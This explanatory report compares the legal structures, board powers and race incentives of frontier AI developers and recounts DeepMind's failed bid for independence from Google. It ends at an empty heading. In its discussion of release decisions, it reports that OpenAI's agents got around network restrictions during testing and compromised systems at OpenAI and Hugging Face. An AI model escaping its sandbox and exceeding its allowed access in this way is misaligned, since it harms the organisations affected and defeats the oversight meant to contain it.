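# Who controls frontier AI: startups, large technology firms and nonprofits compared

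## Who builds frontier AI, and what does it mean to control a developer?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of organizations train models at or near that level. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; the technology firms Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; and xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Mistral is based in Paris, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are based in China. This report calls any organization that trains frontier models a developer, whatever its legal form.

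In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026), who teaches law at Queen's University, compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies promise to benefit humanity, though their legal structures differ considerably. Lévesque concludes that each company resolves conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Testing that conclusion requires distinguishing the several powers that "control" can mean, because company law gives them to different people.

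### Three kinds of developer

A startup is a developer that its founders set up as an independent company to build AI with money from outside investors, even if it has since become very large. A large technology firm is an established company whose other businesses, such as advertising or cloud computing, can pay for its AI work. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

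| Developer | Founding form | Legal form, December 2026 | Who elects the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Startup, 2021 | Delaware PBC, listed in November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the rest |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit, 2015 | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Startup, 2010; Google bought it in 2014 | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; two founders hold most votes |
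| Meta | Lab inside a large technology firm | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes |
| Microsoft | Lab inside a large technology firm | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share |
| Amazon | Lab inside a large technology firm | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share |
| xAI | Startup, 2023 | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares |
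| Mistral | Startup, 2023 | French for-profit company | Its founders and investors |
| Moonshot | Startup, 2023 | Chinese for-profit company | Its founders and investors |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a hedge fund, 2023 | Chinese for-profit company | Its owners, chiefly founder Liang Wenfeng |

Most of these developers are hybrids. OpenAI is a company under a nonprofit. Google DeepMind and xAI began as startups and are now part of much larger firms. Even Microsoft and Amazon, which seem the simplest cases, own stakes in startups. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the operating company when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic. Comparing startups with large technology firms therefore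 means comparing organizations that partly own one another. The three developers at the bottom of the table disclose much less about their internal votes than American listed companies must. The two Chinese developers among them are also subject to state influence that does not depend on votes.

### Directors, officers and shareholders

Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate rules apply to them. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to the law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's tasks. The officers, led by the chief executive, run the company from day to day. Shareholders elect the directors, can usually remove them by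 majority vote, and must consent to certain major transactions, but they do not ordinarily vote on whether to train or release a model.

That subchapter lets a board delegate nearly all of its managerial power to a committee, which may consist of a single director. Delaware law therefore allows a board to give one director the authority to stop a release. The subchapter also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. This is sensible because a director cannot rerun a safety test, but it also means that a board can meet its legal obligations while knowing only what management has chosen to report.

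Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for a defined beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the beneficiaries are the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first or to have the company break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's material critically. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted with due care and in good faith. The usual threshold for a breach of care is gross negligence, according to the State of Delaware.

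This deference protects directors whether they delay a model or release it. Directors who hold back a profitable model for six months because they worry about what it could do have little to fear from a shareholder's lawsuit, provided they can connect the delay to the company's long-run interest. The same is true of directors who release it on schedule after reading a reassuring memo. For most decisions, ordinary company law doesn't force a board to choose profit over safety, and directors face stronger pressure from whoever can replace them.

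### Ordinary corporations, PBCs and nonprofits

Under the Delaware Code, an ordinary corporation's charter can simply state that the company may engage in any lawful act or activity. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must also name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose rather than to shareholders.

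The forms also differ in who may take the surplus. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation or a PBC can receive dividends and keep the gain when their shares rise, and the PBC statute does not cap these returns. A nonprofit must keep its surplus for its purpose, but it may hold shares in a business and spend the proceeds on that purpose. The OpenAI Foundation does this with a stake that was 26 percent in October 2025.

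The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code, sections 361 to 368, sets out the duties of a PBC's directors. These duties are weaker than the name suggests. Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but it assigns no weights to them. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict who fails to balance these interests has not thereby acted in bad faith or disloyally. Those are the findings that can expose directors to personal liability.

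The reporting duty is also modest. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore chooses the standards it uses to assess itself. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it.

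The biggest limit on the balancing duty is that only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Section 365 gives members of the public no claim, even if the company's conduct affects them or they are among the people its named benefit is meant to serve. Under section 367, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

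The difference is very large for companies of this size. OpenAI valued its Foundation's 26 percent at about $130 billion in October 2025, which puts the company at about $500 billion and a 2 percent holding at about $10 billion. Only very large investors, or many employees acting together, could bring such a case against OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, a group of moderately wealthy shareholders could reach the threshold. They would still have to persuade a court that no sensible person could have approved the decision, or that the directors had a conflict of interest or had not informed themselves.

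A shareholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation does not need a minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Companies can limit these suits in other ways. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that SpaceX's filing contained provisions that push shareholder disputes into arbitration and restrict where shareholders can bring them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue it. In the United States, the main enforcer is the state attorney general, who can go to court if directors divert a charity's assets from its purpose. Donors and members of the public usually cannot sue. OpenAI, for instance, spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could finish its reorganization. An attorney general can act without owning a stake in the company, but has many other charities to oversee and learns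 of most decisions late.

Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to favor safety at some cost to shareholders, but very few people can force them to. Whether they do depends largely on who put them on the board.

### Votes without ownership

Shareholders elect boards, but their votes need not be proportional to their ownership. Super-voting shares, usually held by founders, carry more votes than ordinary shares. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes whenever 10*f* > 1 − *f*, which means *f* is larger than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

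Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can decide the company's board elections by themselves because together they control a little over half of all the votes. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a candidate needs a majority of the voting power present. Holders of Class A and Class B shares voted on ten directors in June 2026, including Page and Brin, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

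SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, gives each Class B share ten votes and lets the Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk controls that class. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which fund overseers pointed out that only a Class B vote can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he could be removed only if he voted for it.

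Companies are increasingly going public with more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had multiple classes, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Ritter also found that technology companies with multiple classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because their founders are good, or because only the most sought-after companies can get investors to accept such terms. Either way, the returns are not evidence about safety.

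The same legal device can also give power to people with no financial stake in a company. Delaware law lets a charter give any class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and normally only that class can then remove them without cause. Anthropic created such a class for its trust, and its *Form S-1* (2026) describes trustees with no financial stake who elect a majority of the board. It also describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and has no economic rights. A special class of stock can thus insulate a board from shareholders to serve either a mission or one man, so a reader has to check who holds it.

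### The power to stop

Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, and exempts it from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies in their filings. But knowing that someone holds a majority of votes does little to show whether anyone would catch a dangerous mistake.

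*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly, as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also be answerable if they fail to act when they should. The paper distinguishes this from technical control, which concerns whether a system can be monitored and shut down at all. The ability to shut a system down does little good unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

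Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a delay fall short of this definition because they are forms of advice, which the recipient can ignore. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to name the person who owns each decision and to show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. They do not treat the number of stops as a score, since many stops may result from vigilant supervision or from sloppy earlier work.

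The standard is demanding. The paper bases it on an analogy with referees, bank supervisors and auditors, and acknowledges that theory does not show its proposals would work. The definition also leaves out judgment, so a person with every power on the list could still make the wrong decision. It is useful because it separates things that company law treats as one. For example, Musk has more authority over xAI than any trustee or committee has over Anthropic or OpenAI, yet nobody at SpaceX can overrule him.

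*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) uses OpenAI's published policy to trace how the company decides whether to release a new model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

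Those further from the release decision have blunter powers over it. The company's board can overrule the chief executive or hire a new one, and the Foundation can replace the board. Either step could stop a release, but only if the people involved hear of the problem early enough and are willing to fight over it. Microsoft has a large stake but, as a shareholder, no vote on the model. A stockholder with 2 percent could sue, but probably long after the release. Outside evaluators can test a model and publish their doubts, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Their finding is slightly too strong for OpenAI, because its safety committee sits in a separate legal entity, although most of the Foundation's directors also serve on the company's board.

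At Anthropic, it is less clear who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releases. The trustees can replace most of the directors, but that gives them power over who serves on the board rather than over releases, and using it takes longer than launching a product. At SpaceX, one man is chief executive and chairman and holds the decisive votes.

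A release is also a late point at which to intervene, because hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have made it all but inevitable. Some harm happens before any release. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around network restrictions during internal training and testing. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers had noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody grasped its significance until an audit in July. The models were still in testing, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented this harm.

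## Why would the kind of organization affect safety?

Someone with the power to stop a release also needs a reason to use it. Most of what a serious AI accident could destroy belongs to people outside the company, while much of the gain from moving fast goes to its owners and staff. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes one among the developers themselves. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, because a catastrophe at one would ruin the others too. The public's losses add to the harm that the developer doesn't bear.

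Other industries have the same problem in a milder form. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list the pressures that usually limit it: customers pay less for unsafe products, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. They think these pressures are the most likely reason that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Advanced AI weakens all of them, because buyers cannot inspect a model, regulators struggle to measure its risks, and many of the people it could harm are not customers.

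A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would cost the world $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion, but a company with $50 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $50 million, a twentieth of that. Askell and colleagues note that companies may underweight the worst accidents for this reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between ordinary and catastrophic accidents. Competition should produce considerable investment against many ordinary accidents, partly because a safer product is often a better one, but frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes.

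An organization's form could affect this calculation by changing who keeps the gains from speed, how much the organization has to lose, or how much its leaders care about people outside it. How much any of these changes would help depends on what rivals do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of rival teams trying to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

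A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team does better by overtaking whenever

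*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be only as safe as Δ/*e* before it tempts the second team to overtake. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose total safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5) by letting the leader win. Halving enmity to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

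The number of teams also matters. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams each choose full precautions, a safety level of 1, while five teams each choose 0.4.

An organization's mission could enter the model through enmity. A team that mainly wants AI to turn out well should mind less if someone else builds it first, while a team whose investors get paid only if it wins should mind a great deal. But Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, *e*, so their model doesn't show what one mission-bound team would achieve among commercial rivals. The derivation suggests that a leader's own goodwill would give it little room to be careful if a more hostile rival were close behind, because the *e*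 in the inequality belongs to the second team, which decides whether to overtake.

### One careful developer among rivals

Gan's model comes closer to an answer because one developer can hold back while the others respond. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. In the baseline, every lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

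If all three labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would cut research to 0.06 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If only one lab made that cut, its rivals would reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. One lab acting alone would achieve about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Gan's formulas imply that this lab would also arrive about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize.

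These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast anything. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50 percent. The breakdown of each lab's motives is more useful here. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by at least

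*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 points of it, the externality among labs for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, 0.25 percent would be enough.

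If this is roughly right, an organization's attitude to the prize matters far more than its patience, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the contest and the externality multiply each other. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done after removing the externality. The contest also accounts for less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower.

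Economists disagree about whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that face a shared risk, which grows as the leader moves further beyond a slowly rising safety threshold. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either racing or holding back can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted society's losses, so a mission that led a firm to count those losses would help it do so.

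*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a failed deployment hurts the developer that waits exactly as much as the one that deploys. The harm therefore cancels out when a developer compares deploying with waiting, so a larger catastrophe does not deter either developer.

The two models differ mainly in what waiting achieves. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that the winner takes nearly everything, so a developer that waits gives up the prize without making anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to do the same, because each can see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safer when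 teams didn't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other.

### When developers can cooperate on safety

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each has a reason to cut corners. Take two developers, and let *p* be the probability that the first assigns to the second being careful. The first developer gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the other is careful, and *d* if neither is. It should be careful when

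*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger benefit from shared caution (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse result when nobody is careful (a lower *d*).

Suppose *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. The first developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival has more than a two in three chance of being careful. If *b* rises from 0 to 1, so that being careful alone does it less harm, the chance only has to be more than one in two.

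Askell and colleagues do not apply these factors to different kinds of organization, but doing so is fairly natural. A large technology firm can survive a lost year in AI, so it should have a higher *b* than a startup that might fail to raise its next round of funding. A nonprofit cannot pay out the profits from beating a careful rival, which should lower its *c*. A close race raises *c* for everyone. OpenAI tried to address this problem in 2018 by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

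This framework leaves some room for optimism because companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward caution and punish cheating. Being first may also be worth less than they think, since in many markets later entrants have done better than pioneers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers start by coordinating on safety research. Industry self-regulation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the more successful Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. They suggest that the institute may do better because it is monitored by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

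### Nonprofits and contract failure

The best-known economic argument for trusting nonprofits is the contract-failure theory, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out in 1980. Someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country usually can't see whether the food arrives, so the owners of a for-profit supplier could deliver less than they promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do this because they aren't allowed to distribute the savings as profit to themselves or anyone else. People who can't judge quality therefore have reason to prefer a nonprofit.

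The theory is about protecting the people who pay, so it only partly covers AI safety. Frontier AI seems to fit one part of it well, since hardly anyone outside a developer can tell how safe its models are. But a developer's customers may be happy with a model that endangers somebody else, and the ban on distributing profit gives those other people no say. Hansmann also thought the argument was much weaker for nonprofits funded by sales, such as nursing homes, than for those funded by donations. A nonprofit selling chatbot subscriptions would be closer to the first group.

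*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to the central step of contract-failure theory, which compares what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each personally gain by cheating. In AI there is another reason to doubt the theory, because managers may want things other than money. The researchers who build the first system of a new kind will be famous whether or not their employer has shareholders.

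The most serious difficulty for a nonprofit is raising capital. It may not distribute profit, so it cannot sell investors a share of it and has to grow on donations, loans and its own surplus. This works for a research institute or a hospital. But Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Donors can't plausibly cover sums like that. A nonprofit that wants to train frontier models must therefore bring in investors, usually through a company that it controls, and those investors expect payouts that the nonprofit itself may not make. The case for trusting the organization then depends on the nonprofit's power over the company.

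### Large technology firms

A firm with large profits from other businesses can delay a model and still pay its staff. It also has more to lose, because customers might stop trusting its email, phones or cloud services if its AI assistant caused a disaster. Askell and colleagues argue that a company takes safety more seriously when it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time, and this describes an established firm better than a new one. Liability should also deter a firm more when it has enough assets to pay damages. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion accident, a firm with $2 trillion in assets could in principle pay the full damages, so it would face the whole expected cost of $1 billion. But even a firm that size could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

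However, concern for reputation makes managers careful about failures that are common and easy to trace, such as a chatbot that insults users or invents a medical dose. It gives them much less reason to guard against an unlikely catastrophe that no customer has seen. Managers at a large firm also want to put AI into existing products, and the safety staff do not set the launch dates or sales targets.

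The effect of the core business is harder to predict. A company that earns its money from search advertising has a reason to go slowly with a chatbot that would make people search less. Once a rival offers such a chatbot, holding back no longer protects that income. The firm then has more to lose from delay than a newcomer does, because the business under threat is also the source of the spare cash that let it be patient. Large firms might therefore look careful for years and then quickly become less careful, without changing their legal form or stated principles.

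### Startups

A startup's founders often hold enough votes to act on their convictions, and they have no older business to protect. If they think a model is dangerous, they can delay it without first persuading the head of an advertising division. They can also hire people who share their concerns. Askell and colleagues expect motives other than profit to encourage responsible development and only rarely discourage it.

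Tan's model suggests that this is too hopeful. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI would be safe with probability π<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with the lower probability π<sub>rival</sub>. If a catastrophe would cost it *D*, it has an additional reason to deploy first, worth

*D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>).

Tan calls this the saviour premium. A founder who puts the two probabilities at 90 and 80 percent and the harm from a catastrophe at 100 units gains 10 units from going first, apart from any profit. If the harm is 1,000 units, the premium is 100. As long as founders trust rivals less than themselves, the more they fear AI, the more reason they have to hurry. Because the premium depends on what founders believe, two founders who each think the other is more reckless will both speed up, although at least one of them must be wrong. A founder's conviction that AI is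 dangerous can therefore lead a startup to spend more on safety while also speeding up the race.

The need to raise money adds to the pressure. A startup without large profits has to keep persuading investors that it is at or near the frontier. If it falls behind, it may raise less, buy less computing power and fall further behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the capital already committed to the industry as a bet on speed, and note that the part already spent on construction cannot be recovered. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse to launch a model, but cannot make investors fund the next round. Voting control protects founders best when the company has cash or steady revenue, so a startup's freedom to be careful may vary a lot from one year to the next.

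A young company also has fewer assets to lose in court, although that is much less true of a startup now worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a startup is similar in size to a large technology firm, but all of its income still depends on AI.

### Predictions

A simpler alternative to these arguments is that a developer's position in the race matters more than what kind of organization it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simulated race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

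The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Individuals playing a short game, with risks that fell only on themselves, differ greatly from a board of directors. Still, the experiment fits the idea that people respond more to the state of a race than to their own temperament.

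If position is what counts, developers of every kind should behave alike when they are equally close to the frontier, and a change of legal form should make little difference. If the kind of organization matters, the following patterns should appear:

- Large technology firms should be slow to release products that could embarrass the rest of the business, and they should keep paying for safety research when AI income disappoints. They should guard against everyday failures more than against rare catastrophes, and become less cautious once a rival's AI threatens their main source of income.
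- Startups should make stronger safety commitments than large firms while their founders hold control, and weaken them around big fundraising rounds or after falling behind. Founders who say they greatly fear AI should keep building near the frontier rather than drop out.
- Nonprofits should give up more speed and revenue for safety than companies do, as long as donations cover their costs. Those that try to stay at the frontier should take on investors and then behave much like startups, except where the nonprofit's directors can still overrule the company's managers.

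## What happened to DeepMind inside Google, and how do large firms govern AI now?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across the full range of intellectual work. Google bought the company in 2014 and promised its founders an ethics and safety board. The founders then spent years seeking a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence from Google, until Google refused in 2021.

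### The sale to Google

DeepMind needed money long before it could have a product. The investor Peter Thiel put in the first $2 million in return for half of the company, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), said Thiel's partners eventually declined to keep investing because DeepMind had nothing to sell.

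Google was keen to buy DeepMind, partly because the father of Google's co-founder Larry Page had done early academic work on AI. To hurry Google along, Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said that AI would be central to Facebook. Zuckerberg was just as excited when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3-D printing, so Hassabis decided that his enthusiasm for AI meant little. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Google closed the deal in early 2014 for £400 million, or roughly $650 million.

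The founders also negotiated over what Google could do with their work, and Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2015 that the terms of the sale also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

These terms mattered to the sellers because they expected AGI to be among the most powerful technologies ever made, and the sale would end any say they had as shareholders over who used it. They would stay on, but as employees whom Google could dismiss. They hoped that a board would keep Google's management from making decisions about AGI alone.

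A promise from Google was easier to believe than one from most listed companies, because Page was chief executive and he and Sergey Brin held most of the shareholder votes. Other shareholders couldn't force them to break a promise, though they couldn't hold them to it either.

### The ethics board

Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, the Ethics Board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. This was a remarkable concession on paper, because Google was agreeing to give up control of the most valuable thing the purchase might produce. Google never published the names of the board's members.

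Musk hosted the board's only known meeting at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015. Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Musk left convinced that Google did not intend to accept limits on its power, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. That December, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, which its founders intended as a counterweight to Google. Google now had a commercial reason not to brief them on DeepMind's progress, and the board did not meet again.

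The board broke up because of the conflict of interest. Google never had to replace it, partly because its main power would begin only when DeepMind had built AGI, a moment that is hard to identify and was then far off. Until that moment, the board had little to decide, and nobody lost anything measurable when it stopped meeting.

Enforcement was the larger weakness. DeepMind was a party to the agreement but could not realistically sue Google, which owned all of it and could replace its directors. The founders might have had their own claim, but they would have been suing their employer and only source of funds over a technology that did not exist yet. The public had never seen the agreement and so could not invoke it. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard of control, the board had a strong legal right but almost no means of using it.

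Two later panels of outsiders at Google did no better, and both depended on the goodwill of the company that created them. In 2016 DeepMind recruited independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals and let them publish their findings. They published criticism, but the panel closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the health team. In March 2019 Google named an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it just over a week later after employees objected to one of the members.

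### The talks on independence

Google reorganized itself in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, which was to own a collection of separate businesses. DeepMind's founders saw an opportunity in this, and the plan that followed was code-named Project Mario, according to Mallaby's biography. It centered on a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

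A majority of nine is five, so neither company could have won a disputed vote without two of the three independents. Control of DeepMind would therefore have depended on how those three were chosen. If Alphabet had picked two of them, it would have kept its majority.

Parmy Olson, who first reported the talks in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, wrote that the founders also wanted a legal structure that nonprofits use. They argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. One candidate was the company limited by guarantee, a British form common among charities. It has no shares, and its members elect the directors and promise to pay a small sum if it fails. Alphabet would have continued to fund DeepMind and received a license to its technology, on condition that Alphabet did not use it for certain purposes, such as weapons.

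This structure would have fixed the main defect of the ethics board. A company without shareholders has no parent that can dismiss its directors, so the nine directors would have had real authority over DeepMind's staff and research immediately. But they would still have relied on Alphabet for money, and Alphabet could have reduced its funding if it disliked their decisions.

DeepMind's leaders told staff about the plan as early as 2017. In 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over. The Verge, summarizing Olson's report, wrote that another board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives," would oversee DeepMind's future work. That board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

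The founders' one serious threat was to leave and take their best researchers. In 2014 they could play Google off against Facebook. After the sale, they could offer investors only a new company that would start without DeepMind's code, its patents or Google's computers. Mallaby puts Google's spending on DeepMind at nearly $1 billion a year, which very few backers could match. Hassabis had turned Musk down for lack of computing power, and a breakaway DeepMind would have had the same problem.

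The founders' position also weakened over time. Suleyman, one of the main advocates of independence, went on leave from DeepMind in 2019 and then took a job at Google. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive that December, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. Page and Brin still had enough votes to insist on a different outcome, but they did not use them. Meanwhile, Google had more to lose from a separation. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* lists some of the research that Google had by then turned into products, including WaveNet, which generates speech, and features for Android phones.

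### Google's side

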